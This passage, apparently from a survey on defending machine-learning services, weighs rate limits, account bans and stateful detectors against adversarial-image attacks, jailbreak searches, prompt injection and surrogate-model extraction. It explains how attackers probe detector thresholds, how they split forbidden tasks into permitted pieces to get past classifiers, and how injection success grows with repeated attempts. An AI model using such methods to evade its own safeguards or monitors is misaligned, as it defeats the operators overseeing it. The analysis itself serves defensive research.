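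Attacks that keep the ℓ2 distance small need far more unflagged queries to achieve a modest reduction in flagged ones. The best modified version of HopSkipJump reduced flagged queries by a factor of about 1.6 but multiplied unflagged queries by more than 1,400, to over a million per image. HopSkipJump uses more than 90% of its queries to test random points close to the boundary, and about half of such points fall on the flagged side whatever the attacker does. To avoid them, the attacker would need to know where the boundary runs, which is what the attack is trying to find out.

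Account bans push the attacker towards harmless queries, but an ordinary rate limit makes it slow to send a million of them. Salmani and colleagues work through the numbers for X, using an attack with 100 flagged queries and a million unflagged ones. If an account survives ten violations, the flagged queries use up ten accounts. At 2,400 posts per account per day, the unflagged queries use up the daily allowance of about 400 accounts. An attacker with only ten accounts could spread the queries over many days, but the attack would then take about six weeks.

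Their own method aims to minimise the total number of queries, counting each flagged query as c harmless ones. The search tests a point 1/(c + 1) of the way along from the harmless end, which is the midpoint when c is 1 and a tenth of the way when c is 9. For the random tests near the boundary, they move the centre of the sample slightly to the harmless side, so that fewer points are flagged, and give the rarer flagged answers more weight in the average. This helps only a little when c is 2 or 5. When c is 1,000, the change to the random tests alone made the final alteration to the image around 40% smaller in many of the experiments.

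One of the budgets tested counts each flagged query as 1,000 towards a total of 250,000, so an attacker can make at most 250 flagged queries. Within that limit, CGBA reached a median distance of just under 10 without modification and under 6 with the modification, on both networks tested. HopSkipJump had needed 953 flagged queries to reach 10. If accounts are banned at the seventh flag, this kind of attack now takes about 36 accounts, down from 137. That is still a serious obstacle for most people, though only a modest one for someone who buys accounts in bulk.

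### Detecting an attack by the resemblance between queries

Stateful detection works even where no class is forbidden. An attack on one picture sends thousands of slightly different versions of it, and Chen, Carlini and Wagner assumed that ordinary customers do not do this. Their system handles each query in four steps.

1. A neural network, the encoder, turns the image into a list of 256 numbers. Chen and colleagues trained it so that a picture and a rotated, shifted or brightened version of it get similar lists, and unrelated pictures get different ones.
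2. The system compares this list with those of the same account's earlier queries, finds the 50 nearest, and takes the mean distance to them.
3. If the mean falls below a threshold, the system treats the query as part of an attack. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of the images would trigger it if someone sent the whole training set in random order.
4. The operator cancels the account and clears its stored queries.

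The defence uses an encoder because comparing pixels directly is too easy to fool. Brightening a picture by 5% barely changes how it looks but puts it a long way from the original in pixel distance. Storing the encoder's short lists also saves space and means the operator doesn't have to keep customers' pictures.

An attacker whose account is cancelled can open a new one and carry on, so Chen and colleagues measure the defence by the number of accounts an attacker uses up per adversarial example. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. The label-only version of the gradient-estimating attack by Ilyas and colleagues took 325,200 queries on average and set off 6,377 detections. The Boundary Attack took 14,720 queries and set off 288 detections.

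There were 51 queries per detection in both cases. The system cannot react until it has 50 stored queries to compare with, so it detected these attacks almost as soon as it could. The number of accounts an attacker needs therefore depends almost entirely on the length of the attack. An attack that needs a tenth of the queries would need a tenth of the accounts.

Chen and colleagues also attacked their own system by disguising each query before sending it. Simple disguises such as rotation or extra brightness still led to more than 100 detections per successful attack. The most effective disguise came from a second neural network, trained to produce versions of a picture that look different from each other but keep the same label. With this disguise, the attack succeeded 76% of the time and used 13,400 queries and 97 accounts. The same attack needed only 12 accounts against a simpler detector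 that compared pixels instead of using an encoder.

They also calculated how much money and time an attacker would need to stay on a single account. Suppose the system stores the last 10,000 queries, and the attacker always knows when the next query will trigger detection. The attacker can first send 10,000 filler images to displace the stored queries. Doing this 97 times takes nearly a million queries and costs about $1,500, compared with about $20 for the same attack on an undefended service. If the system instead stores every query for 100 hours, the attacker has to wait 97 times and needs over a year.

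### Blacklight

Attackers can evade account bans by switching accounts. When Li and colleagues tested the same system against attackers who did this after each ban, between 78% and 100% of the attacks succeeded. The system detected one in every 51 attack queries, or just under 2%.

Their alternative, Blacklight, keeps one store of fingerprints for all accounts. To make a fingerprint, it first rounds the image's pixel values coarsely, so that tiny changes disappear. It then slides a window of 20 or 50 values along the image and converts the contents at each position into a code, using a one-way function and a secret value. From the thousands of resulting codes, it keeps 50 by a fixed rule. Two nearly identical images share most of their windows and therefore most of their codes. Blacklight refuses to answer any query that shares more than 25 codes with an earlier query from any account.

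Refusing a query is milder than cancelling an account, because an honest customer who triggers the system by accident loses only one answer. An attacker also gains nothing from having a hundred accounts. Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four image datasets and allowed each attack 100,000 queries. The average number of queries before detection ranged from 2 to 48, and no attack succeeded while Blacklight was refusing the queries it recognised. False alarms stayed below 0.1%. The fingerprints of a million queries fit into about two gigabytes.

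The store can't grow for ever, so the operator empties it regularly, perhaps once a day. An attacker could stop at each refusal and resume after the next reset. For one picture, the fastest attack would then need 1,092 resets on average, or about three years if resets are daily. But unrelated pictures don't resemble each other, so an attacker could work on a thousand at once and have them all ready at about the same time.

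### Why refusals help the attacker

Three years later, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues beat Blacklight and three similar systems in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023). Disguising queries had mostly failed before then, because changing them enough to get past the detector also spoiled the information the attacker wanted. The new attacks work out how much change is needed to avoid detection.

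The attacker can learn from each response whether a query was too close to an earlier one, because the system refuses queries that are too close and answers the rest. By trying larger and smaller differences, the attacker can find the smallest one that usually gets through. The attack then proceeds as before, but with its steps and random variations enlarged to about that size. If the system still refuses a query, the attacker tries another variation. The secret value that Blacklight uses to make its codes doesn't prevent this, because the attacker doesn't need to know how the codes are made.

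Chen and colleagues had considered this kind of leak in their own design. They calculated that an attacker could extract only about 5.6 bits of information per cancelled account, so learning much about the encoder would take thousands of accounts. A refusal also reveals up to one bit, but it uses up only one query. Refusing queries instead of banning accounts therefore made the detector easier to probe, although it also made extra accounts useless.

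On CIFAR-10, the success rate of the gradient-estimating attack against Blacklight rose from 0% to 99%. The attack took 1,540 queries on average, compared with about 900 against an undefended classifier. On ImageNet, its success rate rose from 0% to 100%, with 10,551 queries. For every combination of defence and image collection, at least one of the six attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time. Against Blacklight on ImageNet, three of the six succeeded only 38% to 50% of the time, but an attacker needs only one that works. At the prices of commercial services, the defence added between less than a dollar and about $18 to the cost of an attack.

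Feng and colleagues defeated Chen and colleagues' account-based system without the new method, by running ordinary attacks and opening a new account after each ban. The quickest attack needed two accounts. The slowest needed 21 and made 1,063 queries, again about 51 per account. The detector performed as it had in 2019, but attacks now needed fewer queries.

Feng and colleagues made Blacklight stricter, so that it also refused queries that resembled each other less. False alarms on about a million ordinary images rose from 0.2% to 0.9%. On a service with a million honest queries a day, that would mean 9,000 wrongly refused instead of 2,000. Every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time, because the attacker measures the new threshold in the same way as the old one and moves the queries further apart. If the queries are too far apart, the answers stop being useful, but in these tests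 the service became noticeably worse for customers before the attacks failed.

Other repairs did little better. Replacing Blacklight's fingerprints with either of two well-known image-matching methods left the gradient-estimating attack with success rates of 96% and 99%. Combining Blacklight with another detector left one attack with a 95% success rate, since the attacker can treat the pair as a single system that either answers or refuses. An operator could also hide the refusal by returning a random label, but Feng and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to detect random labels statistically, and that a customer who sends the same picture twice might get a wrong label the second time.

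Liu and colleagues report that Blacklight detected none of their attacks. It probably helps that their method needs few queries and changes large connected regions of the image at a time, so that early queries differ from each other more than in older attacks. A ban based on flagged queries could still stop the attack. The search has to find where the label changes, and on a filtered service this means sending some queries that the filter forbids.

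### Simulated customers and invisible attackers

All the false-alarm rates above come from simulated traffic, made up of pictures from standard collections in which each photograph is usually unrelated to the next. Among real customers, a shop may upload 30 photographs of the same shoe, a security camera sends nearly the same scene every second, and a program that loses its connection sends the same file again. A detector that looks for similar images could flag all of these as attacks, and none of these studies measured how often that would happen.

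Even the simulated false-alarm rates may be too high for a busy service. At 0.1%, a customer sending 1,800 images a minute would set off nearly two false alarms a minute, and in Chen and colleagues' design a single alarm closes the account. They acknowledge that an operator may need a lower rate. A customer with a small stored history would set off fewer alarms, but the heaviest users, often the best customers, would be most at risk.

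Researchers also simulated the attackers, and assumed what an account costs, how many flags it can receive before it is cancelled, and how long an attacker will wait. The ranking of the defences depends on those assumptions. Cancelling accounts works well even against the attacks of 2023 if accounts are expensive, but an attacker can easily afford 21 accounts per picture if they cost almost nothing.

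Better data would settle these points but would not help against attacks prepared elsewhere. Chen and colleagues write that their approach "by definition can not detect zero-query attacks" and assumes the operator can keep the model secret. They suggest supplementing it by training the classifier on adversarial examples made with other models. When they did this, its error rate on ordinary images rose from 7.8% to 14.6%.

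Li and colleagues simulated an attacker who could calculate gradients perfectly, as an attacker with a copy of the model could, but still sent every intermediate image to the service. One version of this attack needed about three queries on average, and Blacklight detected it 81% of the time. An attacker who has the weights would send only the final image, so Blacklight would have no similar earlier image to match it to.

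## Experiments on language models: how success grows with the number of attempts

An adversarial image gets one picture past a classifier, so someone who wants to post a thousand forbidden pictures has to run a thousand searches, and a rate limit slows every one of them. With a jailbreak, the same wording may work for many different requests. Researchers call a jailbreak universal if it reliably gets forbidden answers whatever the question. The attacker has to search for it only once, and each answer afterwards takes about as much effort as an ordinary query.

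Say the search takes Q queries, the attacker has m forbidden questions, and the finished prompt needs u queries per question because it sometimes fails. The average cost of an answer is then

Q / m + u

With Q at 100,000 and u at 2, a single answer takes 100,002 queries, but 10,000 answers take an average of 12 each. If the attacker posts the prompt online, everyone else needs only 2 queries per answer. An operator can't restrict that use with a rate limit, because honest customers send far more than two queries. The limit has to stop the search for the prompt, because once the prompt exists, the operator can only find it and block it.

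Many jailbreaks are narrower than this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives four measures of how serious a jailbreak is: how broad it is, how much it adds to what the attacker could already do, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily other people can get hold of it.

### Where the attempt counts come from

The best figures on success by number of attempts concern a related attack, prompt injection. The attacker hides an instruction in something that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) will read while working for somebody else. For example, an email might contain hidden text telling the agent to forward its owner's messages. The attacker needs no account with the model company, and one email sent to a thousand inboxes makes a thousand attempts, each through a different person's account. Rate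 limits therefore do even less against injection than against jailbreaks, but the tests show how quickly the chance of success rises with repeated attempts.

Much of this evidence comes from Gray Swan, a security firm that runs public competitions. In one, reported by Dziemian (2026), 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, nearly 600 per person, and broke every model at least once. Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, describes a Gray Swan contest with about one policy violation in every 25 chats. Towards AI reports that attackers in tests on the same platform broke nearly all the agents within 10 to 100 attempts.

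Competitions show that a crowd of attackers will eventually succeed. They are less useful for estimating how many attempts one person needs, which an operator would want to know when setting a rate limit.

### From one attempt to two hundred

The table compares measured results for several Anthropic models with the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n, which assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. The Claude Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and cover strong injection attacks that Gray Swan collected. The Opus 4.6 figures, which VentureBeat took from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, are for an agent without extra safeguards that operates a computer through its screen. The rest come from Anthropic's September system card. For these, Gray Swan ran 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, choosing attacks from its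 competitions that had worked on several models.

| Model | Success at one attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Equal, independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 15 | 6.5% | 8.6% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 15 | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 15 | 1.0% | 1.5% |

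The tests differ, so comparing models across all the rows makes little sense. The predictions for the newest models are rough because Anthropic rounds the single-attempt rates.

The simple formula slightly overestimates the attacker's success rate up to about 15 attempts, and greatly overestimates it by 100 or 200. If each attempt against Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the success rate would have passed 78.6% on the eighth attempt, but it was only 78.6% after 200. The likely reason is again a mix of easy and hard targets. (Anthropic's later version of this test has 14 scenarios, and 78.6% is 11 out of 14, so the attacks probably never succeeded in three of them.) Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, may be a more extreme case. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of its system card, reports a success rate of 0.1% after one attempt and still near zero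 after 100, where the formula would give 9.5%.

This flattening is good news for operators, but the published curves stop very early. At 60 queries a minute, 200 attempts take three minutes and 20 seconds. An attacker with one account could make 86,400 attempts in a day, and these tests don't show how high the success rate would be by then.

VentureBeat compared four developers in mid-2026 and found that only Anthropic reported injection results by number of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* puts the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol at about 0.05% for direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's instructions, and 3.77% for hidden ones. The second figure is a little lower than Opus 4.5's 4.7%, but the success rate at 100 attempts could be almost anything, depending on whether the successes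 are spread evenly or concentrated in a few weak places.

The measured success rate also depends on how researchers arrange the attempts. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks. A success rate reported without an attempt count is therefore hard to use for setting a rate limit.

### Filters work best against attackers with few attempts

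Gray Swan has also built an automated attacker called Shade. It trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against older Claude models, then ran it on the same scenarios against newer ones, with 200 attempts at each scenario. Anthropic reports the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The safeguard in this test was a set of probes, which inspect incoming material for hidden instructions before the model acts on it.

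| Attack on Fable 5.1 | Probes | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shade | Off | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Shade | On | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Stronger version of Shade | Off | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Stronger version of Shade | On | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |

In nine scenarios, all 200 attempts by the ordinary version failed. If every attempt had a 9.26% chance of success, the chance of 200 failures in a given scenario would be about four in a billion. The successes were clearly concentrated in the weaker scenarios.

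In both pairs of tests, the probes cut the success rate per attempt to less than a quarter of what it was without them, but they protected only two of 38 scenarios against the stronger attacker. An attacker with a 12.8% chance per attempt will usually fail with one attempt but succeed in almost any scenario with 200. A filter like this is much more useful if something else limits the number of attempts, which is probably the best argument for having a limit.

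Anthropic considers the test unusually generous to the attacker, who trained on the same scenarios used in the test and ran no risk of detection. The results also reflect the whole service more than Fable 5.1, the model named in the table. A classifier passes requests that look like hacking to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the test of ordinary Shade without probes, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded.

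### Attackers who learn nothing, and attackers who hardly need to

Success grows slowly with the number of attempts if the attacker gets no feedback. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public challenge to email an assistant running on Opus 4.6 and make it reveal a file of secrets. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and the secrets never leaked. The assistant had instructions not to reply, so the senders couldn't tell which attempts had come close. If the attempts had been independent, no successes in 6,000 would suggest a success rate below about 0.05% per attempt, compared with 17.8% for the same model in the screen test.

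The senders were mostly curious strangers, and their attempts weren't independent. After about 500 emails, the assistant wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated exercise, and when it read emails in batches, a few obvious attacks led it to treat the rest with suspicion. Irarrázaval eventually had it process each email separately. The experiment also cost more than $500 in model fees, and Google suspended the assistant's email account for three days, which would have been enough for an attacker who only wanted to cause trouble.

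Automated jailbreaking tools from 2023 and 2024 already used one language model to reword a prompt each time another refused it. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran two such tools, PAIR and TAP, against recent Anthropic models, using 7,826 harmful requests and an open-weight model as the attacker. An answer counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated it harmful.

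TAP writes several versions of a prompt, keeps the promising ones and rewords them in the next round. It succeeded on 8.5% of requests against Opus 4.8, 5.0% against Fable 5 and 8.8% against Fable 5.1. More than half of the successes against the two Fable models came in the first round. Franco concludes that further rounds help the attacker little.

That conclusion holds for short searches. TAP was limited to three rounds here, which allows roughly two dozen prompts per request. PAIR could try up to 96 and succeeded 7.7% of the time against Opus 4.8, on a smaller selection of requests. But it stopped as soon as its own scorer reported a success, and the judges rejected about 85% of those reports. Because it often stopped with a useless answer, a more careful attacker would probably have succeeded more often.

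An attack that involves no search matters more for rate limits. It rewrites the request once with a persuasive framing, such as a professional reason for asking, and sends it. This worked on 0.4% of requests against Fable 5 and 3.0% against Opus 4.8, but on 7.6% against the newer Fable 5.1, almost as often as TAP. Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, which may account for some of the increase. A limit on the number of queries can't stop an attack that needs only one. Fixed disguises such as ciphers, however, worked in at most 0.2% of nearly 47,000 attempts on each of the two models Franco tried them on.

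The wording of the prompt can also change how fast success grows. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) finds that success grows slowly, as a power of the number of samples, when the attacker adds nothing to the request, and exponentially when the attacker injects an adversarial prompt. A plausible explanation is that a good injection makes even requests that usually fail fairly likely to succeed, so repeated attempts behave more like the simple formula. If so, a curve measured with weak prompts could make a rate limit look safer than it is.

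### People against safety classifiers

All of Franco's tests, and most of Anthropic's injection tests, leave out some of the protection a model normally has. Safety classifiers have made universal jailbreaks much harder to find. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes a public challenge to break Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which check both prompts and answers. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Over seven days, participants spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats. Four of them got harmful answers to the eight test questions, and the challenge produced one fully universal jailbreak.

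That is about 81 chats an hour per person. A cap of 60 queries a minute would not have slowed any of them down. People who attack by thinking up new ideas spend most of their time thinking, so a rate limit mainly affects automated attacks.

Later results look better for the defender. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody found a universal jailbreak in the bug bounty for these classifiers and their successor, Constitutional Classifiers++. Anthropic also hired outside testers to attack Fable 5.1's protections against misuse for hacking. Trajectory Labs sent over 6,500 requests in about 74 hours, again a little under 90 an hour, and found no universal jailbreak. 10a Labs ran over 6,700 prompts without getting anything an attacker could use as a weapon.

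These tests are small compared with the public challenge. If universal jailbreaks still turned up once in every 300,000 chats, as they did there, 6,500 requests would have only about a 2% chance of finding one. The testers are specialists, so their failure is somewhat more informative, but it can't show that the newer protections are stronger.

Trajectory Labs did get partial results in ten sessions where its testers split a forbidden task into pieces that Anthropic's policy allows, such as explanations and small general-purpose programs. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the real goal but let the pieces through. Four of the sessions ended with a working exploit, in each case with a second, weaker model supplying the critical steps. The approach took a lot of manual work and didn't carry over from one task to another. But harmless-looking pieces produce few flags, so bans based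 on the number of flags would do little to stop it.

### Price, speed and flags

A rate limit should help most against automated search. In February 2026, Davies and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, reported universal jailbreaks that took 660,000 queries and $330 against Anthropic's classifiers, and 800,000 queries and $210 against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The attacks triggered many flags, but the accounts were exempt from bans.

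At those prices, cost hardly matters, and the time needed doesn't matter much either. With a cap of 60 queries a minute per account, ten accounts can send 660,000 queries in about 18 hours and 800,000 in about 22. Lowering the cap to a tenth would add only seven or eight days and would inconvenience many customers.

Flags could be a much bigger obstacle. Suppose that only 1% of the 660,000 queries drew a flag, that the operator closed each account at its seventh flag, and that a new account cost $2. The attacker would use up 943 accounts and spend nearly $1,900 on them, almost six times the price of the queries. If half the queries drew a flag, the attacker would need about 47,000 accounts, costing $94,000. These proportions are made up. The researchers' accounts were exempt, so the experiment can't show how far an ordinary attacker would have got.

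The $2 figure is the weakest part of the calculation. If the operator ties accounts to a checked identity and a banned person can't easily come back, even a few dozen flags may be too many for an attacker. Anthropic acknowledges that its hacking classifiers still block some harmless and borderline work, so a strict rule about flags would also harm honest customers, especially security professionals, whose ordinary work looks most like an attack.

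An operator who can't establish users' identities could look for related queries across all accounts. Sabolić and colleagues found in November 2026 that stateful classifiers cut the success rate of one standard attack from 77% to 0% and of another from 80% to 9%, but attacks adapted to the defence succeeded up to 100% of the time. As with images, a detector that stops existing attacks may fail once attackers study it.

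### Using the time to block a whole family of attacks

An operator who gains a few hours can also use them to change the system under attack. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes that operators watch for new jailbreaks and block each family of attacks after seeing a few examples, rather than try to build a filter that stops every jailbreak in advance.

1. The operator checks answers after the service has sent them, and finds one that a jailbreak produced.
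2. A language model writes imitations of that jailbreak, in the same style but with other forbidden requests. Peng and colleagues generated 1,000 for each family.
3. The operator retrains the filter on the imitations together with ordinary prompts, so that it learns to tell them apart.

Peng and colleagues tested this on six families of jailbreak and three language models. After a single example from each family, the retrained filter cut the success of further attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240. Against altered versions, such as Morse code in place of a simpler cipher, the factor was more than 15. A simpler method, in which a model writes text patterns to block, also worked well against the original families but lost more of its effect on the altered ones. Retraining barely increased refusals of ordinary prompts, but those prompts came from the same collection used in training,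 and a real service's customers may be less predictable.

Even the smaller factor would help substantially when combined with bans. Suppose a jailbreak works half the time, and retraining cuts its success rate uniformly by a factor of 15, to about 3.3%. The attacker now needs 21 attempts for a 50% chance of at least one success. If every failure is flagged and the provider closes an account at its seventh flag, the attacker uses up about three accounts to do what used to take one or two queries.

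The experiment was easier for the defender than a real attack would be. Peng and colleagues fixed the altered versions in advance, so nobody probed the retrained filter and adapted to it. Some of the families were also disguises of a kind that barely worked on Franco's targets in 2026. The persuasive rewordings that did work look much more like ordinary requests and may be harder to filter without refusing honest ones.

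A quick response also depends on noticing the jailbreak soon enough. Peng and colleagues assume that the operator can recognise a harmful answer afterwards, and note that the value of responding quickly depends on how people misuse the model. Blocking a prompt after the fifth answer may prevent most of the harm if the attacker needs a long series of answers, but it is too late if the attacker needs only one. An attacker who searches for a jailbreak on the service gives the operator thousands of failed attempts to learn from before the first success, whereas one who arrives with a finished prompt may provide no example until it has already worked.

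## Experiments with a copy or a similar model: attacks prepared offline

An attacker who prepares a prompt or image offline has usually tested it on another model, and its chance of working depends on how closely that model resembles the target. Researchers have tried substitutes ranging from a copy of the target's own weights to models that other companies trained separately. To judge how much a rate limit would help in each case, we need to know how many queries the attacker must send to the live service beforehand and how often the finished attack then works there.

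### The same weights

If the service runs only the weights that the attacker has, and always gives the same answer to the same input, an attack that works on the copy will also work on the service. The attacker needs to send the service only one query, so even a limit of one query a day wouldn't stop the attack.

The standard way to attack a language model using its weights is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It adds a string of meaningless text to a forbidden request and improves the string step by step. In *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026), the string starts as 20 exclamation marks. At each step, the attack uses the gradient to pick promising replacements, tests 128 altered strings, and keeps the one most likely to make the model begin its reply with "Sure, here is". Ten steps were enough to get harmful answers to 99% of requests from a very small model, Qwen2.5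 with half a billion weights, and to 73% from the version with 7 billion.

Longer searches take a lot of computing. *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* (2023) reports that 500 steps took about 12 hours on two high-end graphics processors. With 128 strings per step, the same search on a live service would take 64,000 queries, which one account could send in about 18 hours at 60 a minute. So a copy doesn't necessarily make the search much faster. It does supply the gradient, without which most of the 128 strings would be poor guesses, and it hides the search from the operator. If the operator flagged all 64,000 queries and closed each account at its seventh flag, the attacker would need more than 9,000 accounts.

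An attacker hardly needs the weights of a weakly protected model. Against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, ready-made templates such as role-play framings succeeded on 94% of requests within ten tries, and PAIR, the rewording tool that Franco also used, succeeded on 97%. Both did better than GCG, and both work with black-box access. But Ehghaghi and colleagues also compared a newer model, Qwen3-4B, with a version that had received extra safety training. The training cut PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75% but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. They attribute the difference to the training data, which consisted of natural-language prompts, while GCG produces strings unlike anything in it. An operator who tests a model only with attacks that are possible through the service could therefore badly misjudge how well it would resist an attacker who had the weights.

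Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, says it tests every leading open-weight model and has never needed more than a few hours to break one (*Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Cognitive Revolution podcast, 2026).

### What the copy leaves out

A real service differs from the bare weights in several ways, any of which can make a tested attack fail. The most important difference is a filter that the attacker doesn't have. If a prompt works 90% of the time on the copy, but the operator's safety classifier stops 95% of such prompts, the prompt will work about 4.5% of the time on the service.

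Hidden instructions are easier for an attacker to deal with. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that a chatbot receives the user's text inside a larger prompt that the user can't control. An attacker with a copy of the model can invent a dozen plausible versions of that prompt and keep only an attack that works with all of them.

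A model's answers to the same prompt can vary randomly, so the attacker can run each prompt on the copy many times to see how reliably it works. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) collect ten answers to each prompt, score how helpful and harmful each answer is, and distinguish the average score from the best. A prompt with a high best score but a low average will probably fail for an attacker who can make only one or two live queries.

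The operator may also replace the model after the attacker has obtained the copy. How much this helps depends on how far the new model differs from the copy in the behaviour the attack exploits.

### KataGo

The attack on KataGo shows what an attacker can do with unlimited queries alone. KataGo is a free program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues ran it on their own machines and trained another program to beat it. They let themselves evaluate KataGo's neural network on any position, but did not use its weights to compute gradients or as a starting point for their own program. The copy therefore gave them only the network's outputs, and a rate limit restricts how many of those an attacker can get.

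The training worked as follows.

1. The attacking program starts with random weights and loses almost every game.
2. It plays an early, weaker version of KataGo and learns only from its own moves, since the aim is to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
3. Once it wins often enough, the researchers switch to a later version, and eventually let KataGo look further ahead before each move.
4. When the attacking program looks ahead itself, it uses KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

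The first attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead, and training it took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from doing this, and the attack lost all of the next 1,000 games.

They trained again with the rule in place and found a different weakness. The new attack lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo often estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until one move before the capture. The attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a KataGo that played without the added rule and examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best human players. Training the attack took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, or about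 six years on a single graphics processor of the type they used. The attacking program plays Go poorly and loses to human amateurs.

A rate limit could have made this attack impractical to develop. At ten minutes a game, the 1,000 test games would have taken one account a week, and training a program from random weights takes far more games than testing it. The attacking program also examines up to 600 positions before each move and queries KataGo's network at those where it would be KataGo's turn. That could mean hundreds of queries per move, which a website that only offers games wouldn't allow. But anyone can download KataGo and prepare the attack offline, so an operator who hosts KataGo would first encounter the attack in a game it loses.

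The same attack did much worse against other strong Go programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, without any practice against either. It was still predicting KataGo's replies, so its predictions were often wrong. A person could adapt better. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the attack from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also beat Leela Zero. Other people have since used it against ELF OpenGo and several more programs. Many Go programs evidently share the weakness, though the exact moves that exploit it differ. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

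### A model trained further from the same base

A company may train an open-weight model further and keep the result private. The attacker then has the original model, which is closely related to the target but not an exact copy.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested how much further training changes a model in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. They trained a 3-billion-weight Llama model on three different datasets and saved 13 versions along the way. They attacked some of these versions with soft prompts, which are lists of numbers fed straight into the model in place of words. Many of these attacks worked as well on the other versions as on the one they were made for, but soft prompts almost never transferred between models from different developers. Ordinary text services don't accept soft prompts, so attackers can't use this method against them. However, the result suggests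 that further training leaves most of a model's inner workings unchanged.

When the attack prompts are ordinary text, the attacker can use the base model to choose which ones to send. *One Leak Away* (2025) trained a predictor on the internal activity of a Llama 2 model and on results from several models derived from it. The predictor's accuracy was about 75% or more in predicting which jailbreaks would also work on another derived model that was not used in training.

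Suppose 20 out of 100 prompts would work on the target, and the predictor correctly classifies 75% of the prompts that would work and 75% of those that wouldn't. It selects 15 good prompts and 20 bad ones. If the attacker sends only selected prompts, the chance of success per query rises from 20% to 43%, and the average number of tries needed for a success falls from five to just over two. With so few tries needed, the more important benefit may be that fewer of them fail and draw a flag.

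### Building a surrogate from the target's answers

If no similar model is available, the attacker can build a surrogate by extraction. This requires querying the target, so a rate limit still has some effect. Papernot, Jha and colleagues gave the first practical demonstration, using handwritten digits, in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016).

1. The attacker collects a small set of images, such as ten examples of each digit.
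2. The attacker sends them to the target and records the labels.
3. The attacker trains a surrogate on the labelled images.
4. For each image, the attacker uses the surrogate to work out which small changes would most affect the label, and adds the changed image to the set. This doubles its size and concentrates the new queries where the target's answers are likely to vary.
5. The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4 several times, then computes adversarial examples on the surrogate and sends them to the target.

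Doubling a set of 100 images six times takes 6,400 queries. Papernot and colleagues built a surrogate this way from their own handwriting to attack a digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind. Its adversarial examples fooled the target 78.72% of the time, and starting instead with 150 images from a standard collection raised this to 84.24%. The two surrogates got 67% and 81% of ordinary digits right, compared with about 95% for the target, but a surrogate only has to make mistakes similar to the target's to be useful in an attack.

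Attacks on simpler targets took fewer queries. With 800 queries, the attack fooled a classifier on Amazon's service 96.19% of the time and one on Google's 88.94% of the time. Those 800 queries were enough to prepare 10,000 adversarial images. At 60 queries a minute, they would take about 13 minutes.

These are early results on an easy task, and the conditions favoured the attacker. Each pixel could change by 30% of the brightness range, nearly ten times the 8/255 limit common in later experiments, although people could still read the digits. Both classifiers misclassified about 8% of unaltered digits. On colour photographs of traffic signs, with changes of the same size, the attacks succeeded between 64% and 69% of the time. The surrogates for those attacks started from 500 or 1,000 images, which means 32,000 or 64,000 queries after the same doubling.

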